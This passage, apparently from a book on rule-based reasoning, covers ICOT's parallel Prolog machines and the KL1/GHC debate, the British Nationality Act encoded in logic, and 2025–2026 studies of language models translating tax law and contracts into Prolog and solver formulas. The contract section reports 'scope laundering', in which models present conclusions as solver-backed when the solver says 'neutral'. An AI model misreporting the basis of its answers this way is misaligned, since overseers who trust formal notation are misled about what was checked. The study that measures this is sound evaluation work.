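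ICOT first built a single-user workstation, the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), which ran a version of Prolog. It then connected 64 processors of the second PSI model into the Multi-PSI, and finally built the Parallel Inference Machines (PIMs). The speeds in the table come from Ueda and Furukawa.

| Machine | Date | Processors | Inferences per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | December 1983 | 1 | 35,000 |
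| PSI-II | December 1986 | 1 | 330,000 |
| Multi-PSI | March 1988 | 64 | 5 million |
| PIM/m | 1992 | 256 | 200 million |
| Target in the plan | | about 1,000 | 100 million to 1 billion |

The PIM/m therefore reached the lower end of the target with a quarter of the planned processors. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* describes five PIM models, including one with 512 processors. Warren called the speed outstanding, though he noted that an inference on the parallel machines involved slightly less work than one in Prolog.

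The parallel machines ran a new language, KL1, and an operating system, PIMOS, which ICOT wrote entirely in KL1. The first version of PIMOS took half a year and had 44,000 lines, and the version for the PIM/m had about 200,000. Warren compared building the machine and its operating system to climbing Everest, a feat that opens people's minds without bringing immediate economic benefit. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, praised KL1 for making parallel programs easier to write and preventing a common class of errors, in which one process uses a result before another has finished producing it.

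### Why ICOT gave up backtracking

In the early years ICOT used Prolog for everything, including the operating system of the PSI, and Furukawa's colleagues were impressed by how quickly they could write software in it. But Prolog carries out a single search one step at a time, and ICOT needed many processors to work on a problem together and exchange results as they went.

Backtracking is awkward to run on several processors at once. Suppose one processor looks for a dish while another checks whether the dish suits Ana. The first picks the lasagne, and the second starts checking it. If the first then backtracks and switches to the risotto, the second must undo its work on the lasagne, and so must every processor that has received a result from it. If the machine tries both dishes at once, it has to store two values for the same variable and track which results depend on each value. The problem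 is worse for an operating system, because it cannot take back a page it has already printed.

In 1981 Keith Clark, who had described negation as failure, and Steve Gregory published a language that got around this. They adapted an idea from notations designed by Edsger Dijkstra and Tony Hoare, in which a program commits to one of several options. ICOT invited Clark and Gregory to Tokyo in October 1983, along with Ehud Shapiro, who had extended their language. Shapiro read ICOT's list of requirements for KL1 and said it had "too many good features". According to Ueda, the group then looked for the smallest addition that would turn logic programming into a language for concurrent processes. Ueda's answer, in December 1984, was Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). A prototype took a day and a half to write, and ICOT made GHC the core of KL1 early in 1985.

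The addition is a vertical bar that divides the conditions of a rule into a guard and a body:

```
conclusion :- guard | body
```

The guard contains tests that can inspect the variables in a question but cannot give them values. If a test needs a missing value, the rule waits until another process supplies it. Once a guard succeeds, the machine commits to that rule, discards the alternatives and runs the body, which can supply values. If several guards succeed, the machine picks any one of those rules; if none succeeds but some are waiting, the question waits too; otherwise the question fails (Tick and Korsloot, 1990). Such languages are called committed-choice languages. Since only the chosen rule can supply a value, no process has to undo its work.

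Ueda (1985), in *Guarded Horn Clauses*, concedes that the bar corresponds to Prolog's cut. However, a cut can appear anywhere, while every GHC rule has exactly one bar. The order of GHC rules also does not matter, so a rule for numbers below 10 and a rule for all other numbers each need their own test, because the second cannot rely on the first having failed. Unlike an XCON rule, a GHC rule states in full when it may apply, although another rule may apply as well.

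### A dish for Ana

Here is a GHC program with three rules. The word `true` stands for an empty guard or body.

```
1  dish(D)             :- true | D = lasagne.
2  dish(D)             :- true | D = risotto.
3  suits(risotto, ana) :- true | true.
```

Read declaratively, the statements mean that lasagne and risotto are dishes and that risotto suits Ana. The query `dish(D), suits(D, ana)` means "which dish suits Ana?", and the rules imply that the answer is risotto. Given the same statements in its own notation, Prolog would try lasagne, reject it because it does not suit Ana, then backtrack and return risotto.

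In GHC, both conditions of the query start at the same time. The second has to wait, because rule 3 applies only if D is risotto, and GHC cannot set D while testing whether a rule applies. The first condition matches rules 1 and 2, both of which have empty guards, so the machine can pick either. If it picks rule 1, it discards rule 2 and sets D to lasagne. The second condition can then resume, but no rule matches `suits(lasagne, ana)`, so the query fails.

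On another run the machine might pick rule 2 and succeed. The shorter query `suits(D, ana)`, for finding what suits Ana, would never finish on this machine because no process supplies a value for D, whereas Prolog would answer it immediately.

Ueda (1986), in *Introduction to Guarded Horn Clauses*, gives a similar example with lists. There are six ways to split a list of five numbers into a front part and a back part, counting those that leave one part empty. Two GHC rules describe all six splits, but the program returns only one, which the machine picks arbitrarily. If another condition requires the front part to contain only the first number, the program fails whenever the machine has picked a different split.

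GHC's positive answers are still sound. If the program returns the risotto, the derivation shows why, and a person can check it line by line. But a failure no longer means that every attempt has failed, which Clark required before a machine could infer a negative. A waiter who concluded from the failure that the kitchen has nothing for Ana would be wrong. The earlier kitchen program gave a false all-clear because a fact was missing, but here all the facts are present. Algorithmic debugging would direct a person to `dish` because it failed to produce the risotto, even though `dish` already contains the rule for it.

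GHC programmers therefore write such programs differently. One process can list all the dishes and another can test each one. Ueda also showed how to automatically translate a Prolog program that searches for every answer into GHC. Whether the search is complete then depends on the programmer or the translator, so somebody must also check that it is.

For other tasks, an arbitrary choice does no harm. Suppose two waiters send streams of orders to one kitchen. The combined stream can take any sequence that keeps each waiter's orders as they were sent. Ueda's rules for merging two streams, read as logic, define exactly these sequences. Backtracking would be useless here, since the cook may already have started on the first order.

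### Warren's objection

Warren told ICOT in 1992 that concurrent logic programming "provides no declarative view of the problem". At best, he wrote, a KL1 program is a declarative description of an algorithm for solving the problem, and in practice programmers using KL1 think only about what the machine does. If nobody uses the logical reading, there is no particular reason to keep the connection with logic.

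In Kowalski's sorting example, Prolog can run the plain definition of a sorted list, though perhaps slowly. A direct version in KL1 would commit to one arbitrary permutation and most likely fail, so the programmer has to write out a method such as quicksort, as Ueda does in the introduction to GHC.

Warren's practical complaint was that KL1 suited neither programmers of large applications, who needed something at least as expressive as Prolog, with built-in search, nor people implementing other languages, who needed something closer to the machine. He also thought software should find opportunities for parallel work automatically, so that programmers need not organise it. Bristol had its own system, Andorra-I, which combined Prolog's search with the core of GHC. Warren therefore had a stake in the argument, but he could also point to a working alternative.

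Clark's main reply in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992) is that, when ICOT had to choose, no other logic language that promised to run efficiently on many processors could express the communicating processes of an operating system. ICOT had also shown that it could build more declarative languages on top of KL1. Clark had helped persuade ICOT to adopt such a language, but with hindsight he was inclined to agree with Warren that Andorra, or the similar extension Pandora, would make a better starting point.

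In *Designing a Concurrent Programming Language*, Ueda (1990) argued that GHC programs still have a logical reading, and related the language to Kowalski's equation. The logical reading gives the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, and the guards supply the control by fixing which information must arrive before other information. GHC improves on Prolog in its treatment of input and output. Prolog reads and prints through commands that have no logical meaning, whereas a GHC program describes its input and output as lists, so the declarative reading covers them too. Ueda also thought that the ability to run a logic program in several directions, for example to join lists or to split them, was usually an illusion, and that programmers did better to state the direction they intended.

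But Ueda also calls GHC a language for describing concurrent algorithms, which is close to Warren's description. They disagree about whether that is enough. It may be enough for someone checking a positive answer, since each rule is still a statement that can be true or false, but it is not enough for someone checking a refusal or an all-clear. Both depend on a failed search, as the kitchen's `safe` does. With committed choice, the checker has to confirm that the program searched everywhere, which requires reading it as an algorithm. Hervé Gallaire, another evaluator, took neither side and wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that it was too early to know whether parallel versions of Prolog would work on large problems.

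### Quasigroups on 256 processors

ICOT's Model Generation Theorem Prover (MGTP), built on KL1, used exhaustive search to produce new mathematics. It works forwards from facts, as Datalog does, but it also accepts rules with alternatives in the conclusion, which Horn clauses don't allow. When such a rule applies, the prover splits the problem into one case for each alternative and works on each separately. It closes any case that leads to a contradiction. If every case closes, the problem has no solution. If no rule can add anything to a case and it contains no contradiction, its facts describe a solution.

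The new results concerned finite quasigroups. A quasigroup is a multiplication table in which each element appears exactly once in every row and every column. Mathematicians ask whether one of a given size exists that also satisfies some equation. Take the equation x·x = x and a table with two elements. The equation fixes 1·1 = 1 and 2·2 = 2. For 1·2 there are two cases. The value 1 would repeat the 1 already in the first row, and the value 2 would repeat the 2 already in the second column. Both cases close, so no such table exists. With three elements there is one:

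```
·   1  2  3
1   1  3  2
2   3  2  1
3   2  1  3
```

In *Automatic Generation of Some Results in Finite Algebra* (1993), Fujita, Slaney and Bennett used MGTP on seven problems of this type, several of which had been open. Stickel reports that one of the open problems took 3 hours on a PIM with 256 processors and would have taken a month on a single processor of the same power. These figures are consistent, since 256 times 3 hours is 32 days. ICOT measured a 220-fold speedup on 256 processors.

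The cases are independent, so little processing power was wasted. MGTP requires every variable in a rule's conclusion to also appear in its conditions, so the facts it derives contain no variables that two cases might share. A processor can work on a case with little need to communicate with other processors. Commitment causes no trouble because the prover pursues all the cases instead of choosing among them. A second version of MGTP, for Horn clauses without this restriction, was much harder to speed up. Stickel called the first version a niche prover, though a useful one.

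Gallaire admired the work but doubted that parallelism could solve every hard problem. If each added two-way choice doubles the size of a search, 256 processors allow only eight more choices in the same time, because 2⁸ = 256.

MGTP's results also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. If the prover finds a table, anyone can check it cell by cell. If it reports that none exists, a sceptic must either trust the prover and the computer or check that every case ends in a contradiction. Either way, there is little doubt about which question the prover has answered. A quasigroup can be fully defined in one sentence, so the translation into logic, which causes so much trouble elsewhere, was easy to get right.

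### Applications nobody had asked for

The quasigroup problems came from mathematicians who wanted the answers. Frank Bennett, one of the three authors, had published on the equations before MGTP was applied to them. ICOT's other demonstrations included legal reasoning, chip design, genetic data analysis and natural language processing. Shapiro (1992) judged that they showed the approach was practical but did not show it was superior, partly because there had been little time and mainly because ICOT had developed them in an "artificial setup". Shapiro thought that the people who need an application should develop it where they need it.

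ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* claims that some of these systems, including the one for legal reasoning, performed well enough for practical use. Its evidence is mostly that they ran dozens to hundreds of times faster on multiple processors than on one. Warren called this the wrong comparison because a program can run 200 times faster on 256 processors and still be slower than a well-written conventional program, or take far more work to write. Clark believed ICOT's claims but said they would remain unproven to the outside world until people who had not helped develop the technology could repeat the results.

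Gallaire had never expected the grand plan to succeed, but he had expected some "actual use" by the end. He found few applications that met a user's real needs and no direct benefit to computer manufacturers yet.

These witnesses were sympathetic to the project. ICOT held the evaluation workshop in June 1992, and the *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* describes the foreign guests as scientists who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it. Clark credited the project with his professorship. Shapiro described the event as psychological warfare by the "Logic Programming Mafia" against the two MITI officials present, with speaker after speaker praising the project and urging the ministry to extend ICOT's life. Their praise should therefore be discounted somewhat, but their agreement that the applications had not proved the case is harder to dismiss.

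Logic programming researchers also had good reason to be grateful for the project, because their field had never had so much money or attention. Fear of the project, or inspiration from it, helped prompt Britain's Alvey programme, research institutes in Germany and Sweden, and MCC, where Lenat began Cyc.

### Why industry did not adopt it

In *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), Tick wrote that most foreign researchers named the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the project's main failure. Ordinary processors had improved faster than ICOT could build special ones. By 1992, Clark wrote, a $5,000 workstation with a good Prolog compiler ran Prolog about as fast as the PSI, and it also ran all the other software people depended on. Warren suspected that commercial parallel machines could come close to the PIM if somebody moved ICOT's software to them.

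The hardware also limited use of the software. ICOT gave its programs away, but the large ones needed an ICOT machine. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reports Furukawa's admission that the version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers was good for learning the language but could not run the large programs.

MITI then spent 2.8 billion yen on a two-year follow-on project that produced a version of KL1 for standard machines. If hardware had been the only obstacle, use should then have spread, but Ueda's laboratory maintained the system only until the early 2000s and then left it alone until 2016. This suggests that hardware was not the only obstacle but doesn't prove it, because by the mid-1990s the excitement was over and companies had little reason to look again. Stickel had already noticed that industry was slow to accept new programming methods whatever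 their merits, and cited the success of MS-DOS and C as evidence that other things matter more.

Warren blamed the organisation as well. MITI had fixed the stages and hardware deliverables of a ten-year research programme in advance, which made it hard to change direction. Most of the staff also went back to their companies after three years.

None of this counts against checkable reasoning. A derivation is as easy to inspect on a cheap workstation as on a PIM, and a ministry can mismanage any kind of research. The Fifth Generation's failure is mostly evidence that special-purpose computers were a bad investment, not that reasoning by explicit rules cannot work.

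The choice of KL1 is more relevant, because it gave up part of what made logic programs easy to check in exchange for parallel speed, but it probably explains little of the commercial result. Prolog kept its search and its declarative reading and ran well on ordinary machines, yet industry did not widely adopt it either.

Knowledge was the more serious obstacle, because faster inference did not reduce the work of writing and maintaining rules by hand, which had already burdened MYCIN and XCON. JIPDEC, which had organised the planning study, noted in 1993 that many Japanese companies had tried expert systems but that the technology could not be expected to spread further, because there was no established method for developing them. Warren thought ICOT had put too much effort into hardware and operating systems and too little into knowledge processing, which was supposed to be its main purpose.

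Speed can also make reasoning harder to oversee. The PIM/m could carry out 200 million inferences in one second, and a person checking one per second nonstop would need more than six years to check them all. Shapiro's halving strategy could in principle find a wrong rule in a well-balanced derivation of that size with about 28 questions. But ICOT reported its results as speeds and speedups, and neither Warren nor Shapiro mentions a test of whether the derivations helped anyone catch a mistake.

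## Law as a logic program: the British Nationality Act and its successors

Statutes seemed to avoid the work of extracting rules from specialists, because Parliament had already written the rules down. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student in Kowalski's group at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) explain in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that they chose the Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and so new that no body of court decisions yet affected its meaning. About 150 of the rules, covering how people acquire citizenship, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The complete program would have had about 500 rules.

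### Peter's case

Section 1(1) gives citizenship to a child born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983 if at least one parent is, at that moment, either a British citizen or settled in the country. "Settled" means, roughly, living there with no time limit under immigration law. In the notation of the kitchen program, a shortened version of the rules looks like this:

```
1  citizen(X, E, S)     :- alive(X, E), acquires(X, D, S),
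                           on_or_after(E, D), not lost(X, D, E).
2  acquires(X, D, s1_1) :- born_in_uk(X), born_on(X, D),
                           on_or_after(D, 1_jan_1983), qualifies(X, D).
3  qualifies(X, D)      :- parent(Z, X), citizen(Z, D, S).
4  qualifies(X, D)      :- parent(Z, X), settled(Z, D).
```

Here X is a person, Z a parent, D and E are dates, and S is the section that confers citizenship. Rule 2 covers the moment of birth. Rule 1 covers any later date, provided the person is still alive and has not lost their citizenship.

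Sergot and colleagues ran the case of Peter, born in the UK on 3 May 1983, and asked whether he was a citizen on 16 January 1984. Like MYCIN, the program requested the facts it needed and responded to WHY and HOW. The user named William as Peter's father, and the program confirmed that Peter was a citizen. In words, the derivation runs:

```
Peter is a citizen on 16 Jan 1984                  rule 1
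├── he is alive on that date                       user
├── he acquired citizenship on 3 May 1983          rule 2
│   ├── he was born in the UK on that date         user
│   ├── that date is after 1 Jan 1983              computed
│   └── he has a qualifying parent                 rule 3
│       ├── William is his father                  user
│       └── William was a citizen on that date     section 11(1)
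└── he has not lost his citizenship since          failed search
```

An official could compare each step with the Act, which is partly why Sergot and colleagues kept their rules close to its wording. But some of the user's answers involved law as well as fact. To establish that William was a citizen, the user had to confirm that he had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971 on the last day of 1982. An immigration lawyer might need some time to answer that, but the program accepted "yes" without any supporting reasons.

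The derivation of Peter's citizenship could also be valid but reach a false conclusion. Under section 50(9) as it then stood, a man was the father only of his legitimate children. William's citizenship would not have counted if he had not married Peter's mother, but the four rules omit this condition. Sergot and colleagues left it out of the printed dialogue to make the dialogue easier to follow. Handling it properly took a lot of work because, under section 47, a child could become legitimate if the parents married later. Whether someone was a parent therefore had to depend on the date, and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. Once the program had hundreds of rules, the ease of making such a change was "largely a matter of luck".

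No formal check could show that the rules matched the Act. Sergot and colleagues compared the rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. Mathematicians can prove theorems from axioms but have no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves. The team therefore saw no alternative to developing the rules by trial and error.

### Foundlings, ministers and good character

Section 1(2) of the Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A direct translation into a logic program makes the baby a citizen if the program fails to show that the baby has no qualifying parent.

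That condition contains two negatives, and Prolog offers only negation as failure for both. If nobody knows who the parents are, the search for a qualifying parent fails, and the program treats the baby as not having one. This counts as showing the contrary, so the program refuses citizenship to a baby Parliament clearly meant to protect. The outer negative does mean a failure to prove something, but the inner one needs positive evidence, such as a foreign mother who has come forward. Writing rules for everything that could count as such evidence would have meant working through most of the Act, so Sadri's program prompted the user instead.

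Translating the Act also exposed a gap in the law. If somebody later identifies the parents and neither qualifies, the reason for the baby's citizenship disappears, but Sergot and colleagues found no provision for that event. They demonstrated the program to Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act, and who observed, among other things, that such a program could help with drafting. Finding such gaps helps oversight, although the people translating the Act seem to have noticed this one themselves, without the program deriving it.

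Some provisions depend on what would have happened, such as one that applies to a person who would have become a citizen "but for his having died". To handle these, Sadri wrote a second set of rules for people who had died but otherwise met the conditions. Writing them was tedious and required guessing which conditions the drafters had in mind.

Other provisions depend on a minister's opinion. Under section 3(4), the Secretary of State may extend a twelve-month limit to six years if they think fit. The program has one rule for the normal case and another with the extra condition that the minister has so decided. Kowalski's *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989) considers a harder example, section 40(5), which forbids the minister to deprive anyone of citizenship unless satisfied that the person's remaining a citizen is not conducive to the public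 good. Kowalski makes the minister's satisfaction a condition of every rule that grants the power. If the program instead had a rule that a minister who has deprived someone was satisfied, it would infer satisfaction from any deprivation, and the safeguard would never prevent one. Even with Kowalski's version, the program relies on a user to enter that the minister is satisfied. For discretionary decisions on applications, section 44(2) excuses the minister from giving reasons, so there may be nothing further to inspect.

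The Act also contains vague terms that it does not define, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Sadri's program assumed that these conditions held and included the assumption in its answer, for example that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character". This was the simplest treatment available, and perhaps the best idea in the project, because users could see from the answer which judgment a person still had to make.

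### Leith's critique

In *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986), Philip Leith, who had moved from computer science to the law school at Queen's University Belfast, accused the Imperial College team of a "muddled" view of the legal process. The quarrel reached *The Guardian* the next spring, and Kowalski replied there. Leith retells the argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010).

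Its main target is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's theory that most legal rules have an agreed core of meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". The doubt comes from open texture, as with the "adequate" dose in MYCIN's questions, because no definition can settle in advance every case to which someone might apply a word. For example, a one-day-old baby is "newborn" under section 1(2) and a two-year-old is not, but lawyers could argue about a baby of six weeks. On Hart's view, a program can at least handle the core. Leith denies that there is a core. He calls law "agonistic", by which he means that a rule's meaning emerges from a contest between two sides who each want it to mean something different. He imagines two users of expert systems waving their printouts at a judge, each claiming that theirs shows they should win.

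He and John Morison had interviewed barristers, who told them that knowing procedure was more useful than knowing the content of the law, and that almost every result depended on the judge. One barrister specialised in licensing, where rich clients will pay to argue any point, and said the courts had ruled on the meaning of every word of the statute.

The Imperial College team had disclaimed much of what Leith attacked. Sergot and colleagues wrote that they were applying rules mechanically to individual cases and had not addressed the "much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning". They found fewer ambiguities in the Act than they had expected and could usually tell which reading the drafters intended. They also thought the method would suit company rules, such as an airline's refund policy, where courts are seldom involved. But Leith was also answering bolder statements, such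 as Kowalski's 1980 claim that there was "only one language suitable for representing information", first-order logic, and only one intelligent way to process it, deduction.

Leith's evidence comes from barristers, who mostly see contested cases, so it has little bearing on children like Peter, whose parents fill in a form and receive a passport. Still, his argument exposes a weakness in the team's choice of statute. The Act was free of case law in 1983 because it had only just come into force, and every later judgment could change how a rule should be written. The qualified answers also work only if the programmer knows which terms are open. "Good character" is obviously vague, but a dispute can depend on the meaning of a word that nobody thought to mark as open.

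Leith considers the matter closed and quotes Kowalski's 2001 admission that logic programming had not lived up to its most ambitious promises. But in that passage Kowalski was explaining why programmers preferred Java, and he conceded nothing about law. He kept working on the idea, and *Logical English for Legal Applications* (Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo, 2021) presents a restricted form of English that corresponds directly to logic programs, so readers can follow the rules without knowing how to program.

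### Nine translations of the same law

Language models can now do in seconds what took Sadri a summer, though not reliably. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) tested three ways of turning twenty real traffic rules into Prolog. Direct translation got 12 right, and going through Logical English got 11. The best method, which got 15, prompted the model to first work out who does what to whom and fill in missing details of the scene. Twenty rules are too few to rank the methods with much confidence, but even the best got one rule in four wrong. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a model drafts plain if-then rules for Article 6 of the EU's data protection law, along with code in PROLEG, a language for legal reasoning. Legal experts then correct the rules and the code before anyone relies on the program.

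Experts can check a translation more easily if they know where to look. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models formalize ten provisions of EU law and used a solver to find the cases on which any two versions disagreed. Section 1(1) of the British Act can show how this works. Suppose two models produce these versions:

```
A   born in the UK  and  (parent a citizen  or  parent settled)
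B  (born in the UK  and   parent a citizen) or  parent settled
```

A and B contain the same three conditions and differ only in the brackets. The solver searches for combinations of true and false conditions on which A and B give different answers, then drops every condition that makes no difference. This leaves "not born in the UK, parent settled". Another model turns this into a short story about a child born abroad to a parent settled in Britain, and a lawyer reading it can see at once that B is wrong.

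Vernie and Grabmair found that versions with largely matching structure still disagreed on many cases, so reading them side by side is a poor test. Some disagreements were not mistakes. The models split evenly over whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race from biometric data for law enforcement, and legal commentators are also divided on this. Leith's point applies here, because there was no agreed meaning to translate. But the solver located the dispute, which a single translation would not have revealed, and put it in a form that a lawyer could decide. The method detects only disagreement, so it misses any misreading that all nine models share. It also relies on a language model to recognise which conditions in two versions mean the same thing, and no benchmark measures how often that model is right.

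### Tax returns in Prolog

Tax law involves more arithmetic than nationality law, and mistakes cost money. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave language models 100 invented cases under nine sections of the US tax code and asked how much tax a person owed. Answers had to be correct to the nearest dollar. In the direct method, the model calculated the tax itself. In the second, it translated the statute and the facts into Prolog, which calculated the tax. In the third, it received a human-written Prolog version of the statute and five similar cases already translated, and had to translate only the facts.

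They also estimated what errors would cost a firm that accepted liability for them. If a client owes $20,000 and the system calculates $21,000, the cost is the $1,000 overpayment. If it calculates $10,000, the cost is $2,000, because the US penalty for a substantial understatement is 20% of the shortfall. If it calculates $16,000, the cost is zero because the shortfall is below the $5,000 threshold for that penalty. When the system gives no answer, the cost is $270, the average amount an American spends on filing.

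| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, translates statute and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, translates statute and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5, translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| GPT-4.1, translates facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-4.1, the same, if two runs agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40 |

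Prolog helped o3 a great deal. With GPT-5, it produced both fewer right answers and fewer wrong answers than the direct method. The saving with GPT-5 is uncertain because a few large errors dominate the averages, and the margin of error on the $299 is almost as large as the figure itself.

The system gave no answer when its Prolog program crashed, printed unusable output or ran for more than ten seconds. None of these failures indicates that the law is unclear or that the model has misread it. When GPT-5 translated both the statute and the facts, it left a third of the cases unanswered, and a fifth of its answers were wrong. For GPT-4.1, running the model twice and accepting only matching answers was a better filter. This removed only three of the eight errors, but those three accounted for nearly all of the cost.

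The best results depended on people having translated the statute first. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on 35 of the harder tax cases and made them translate the law themselves for each case. The best score was 44.4%. Many of the programs ran without errors but gave the wrong answer. The Prolog methods left more cases unanswered, while direct answers were more often wrong. On appeals against immigration decisions, where officials weigh several factors at once, the highest score came from a model answering directly, although the margins of error overlap. The benchmark leaves out any case for which a model could not produce a working Prolog program with the right answer in two attempts, so it may understate how hard law is to translate into Prolog.

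Neither study tests Leith's objection, least of all the first, whose nine sections had been edited beforehand to make them unambiguous. Jurayj and colleagues say the programs help oversight because an auditor can inspect a program and be certain that it produced the answer, whereas a model's chain of thought may not show how the model reached its conclusion. That is true, but they did not test whether auditors find more mistakes when they have the programs.

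### When the solver answers "neutral"

Contracts are harder to clean up in advance. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) used clauses from ContractNLI, a collection of 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a clause with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the statement follows from the clause, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). A solver tests whether the statement follows by adding its negation to the clause, as with the kitchen's rules, and tests for contradiction by adding the statement itself.

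The collection's original labels recorded how a sensible reader would interpret the contract. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by the strict logical test, 109 labels changed, 89 of them to neutral. Even annotators with training in formal reasoning agreed on only 81% of the examples. Most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed or needed an extra assumption. Wang and colleagues also added variants in which the statement no longer needed the assumption, bringing the set to 610 examples.

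Five models then classified the examples in several ways. In one, they answered directly. In another, they translated the clause and statement into logic, and the solver Z3 computed the verdict. In a third, they also translated the text but worked out the verdict themselves, as if they had run the solver. The last two columns of the table give errors as a percentage of all examples, first for direct answers and then for the solver.

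| Model | Simple answer, % right | Model judges formulas, % right | Solver judges formulas, % right | Wrongly "follows" | Wrongly "neutral" when it follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 20.3 → 3.9 | 2.5 → 5.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 12.1 → 1.1 | 9.8 → 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 17.4 → 8.2 | 6.5 → 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 25.9 → 12.6 | 1.3 → 14.9 |
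| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 30.4 → 11.3 | 4.2 → 27.3 |

*("Wrongly follows" covers examples whose correct label was neutral.)*

Every model scored higher when it judged the formulas itself than when the solver judged them. The solver beat the simple answer only with Claude. Some of the solver's losses came from unusable translations rather than strictness. After three repair attempts, 23.6% of DeepSeek's translations and 28.7% of Llama's were still unusable. Claude had no unusable translations, but its listed misclassifications cover only 12% of examples, while its overall error rate was 25.5%. The published tables do not explain the difference.

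Wang and colleagues attribute the models' higher scores to assumptions that appear nowhere in the text. With strict labels, such assumptions should lower a score, and they often do in the simple answers, where they lead models to label many neutral statements "follows". But they can raise a score when the translation into formulas has lost something in the contract. A model that reads the incomplete formulas can fill the gap from its general knowledge of contracts and reach the right label, while the solver has only the formulas and answers "neutral".

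Wang and colleagues use the term "scope laundering" for cases where a model reports that a statement follows or is contradicted, as though the solver had found this, but running the solver gives "neutral". It occurred in all five models, at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when unusable translations are excluded. For an overseer, this may be worse than an ordinary guess, because people tend to trust formal notation.

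The solver's strictness can be a useful warning. One clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Whether this limits the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement is, strictly, neutral, because the agreement may never state the purpose. Most readers would say that it does, and a lawyer would want to know about the gap before signing. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) gives the same reason for using Z3 in tax law. Catala, a programming language for statutes, requires the programmer to rank conflicting rules in advance, while Z3 reveals cases where the statute leaves a key condition open.

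In other cases the strictness is just pedantic. Another clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". The claim that this may include information given verbally is again neutral, because nothing in the text establishes that speech is a way of disclosing information. No court would hesitate over this, but the solver lacks the kind of everyday knowledge that Lenat wanted Cyc to supply.

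So the strictness is both, though it lacks the worst feature of the old brittleness. MYCIN gave its cholera advice without any warning, whereas a solver that lacks a premise does not draw the conclusion. But "neutral" can mean that the contract does not address the point, that the missing premise is too obvious to write down, or that the translation dropped a clause, and the answer does not show which. Dropped clauses are common. The final column of the table counts only statements that do follow from the text by the strict test, and with GPT-OSS's translations the solver wrongly answered "neutral" to such statements in 18.1% of all examples. A lawyer who receives that many false alarms may stop reading them.

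Wang and colleagues propose that the solver report the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its answer, and that a lawyer accept or reject them. In the first example, the lawyer would see "the agreement states the purpose of disclosure" and could check whether it does. Sadri's program gave a similar qualified answer about Peter's character, but someone had to mark the open condition beforehand, whereas here the solver finds it. If the list included a clause that was already in the contract, the lawyer would also have caught a translation error.

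They have not yet tested the proposal with lawyers, and it would help only with missing premises, whereas models also add premises. One clause required a party to return materials on request within a number of days that the contract left blank, and a model's translation included permissions and continuing obligations that were not in the clause. If a conclusion depends on an invented premise, the solver will report that it follows, and the lawyer will have no list to read.

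## Language models trained to write Prolog

In the tax and contract experiments, a model translates a problem and a separate program works out the answer. This design is best known from three systems of 2023. Logic-LM returns the solver's feedback to the model so it can revise a faulty translation. LINC uses a theorem prover and takes a majority vote over several attempts, in case some of the translations are wrong. In SatLM, the model only states the constraints, and a solver or prover does all the planning and calculation. Using GPT-4, Logic-LM beat chain of thought by about 12 percentage points on ProofWriter, a test of deductions from short lists of facts and rules, and LINC beat it by 26. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) points out that a solver cannot make up for an unfaithful translation, but in 2023 models reasoned so unreliably in prose that translating still worked better.

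On easy problems, that advantage has almost disappeared. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) tested four strong models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on ProofWriter and two similar tests. Each model answered once in prose and once by writing formulas for a solver, with no chance to repair an answer or vote among several. Averaged over the three tests, the models' scores with the solver ranged from 0.63 points higher than in prose to 0.25 points lower. On one test, every model scored 100% both ways.

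ProofWriter problems need at most five steps of deduction, so they also generated longer ones:

| Steps needed | Chain of thought, % right | Solver, % right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 |

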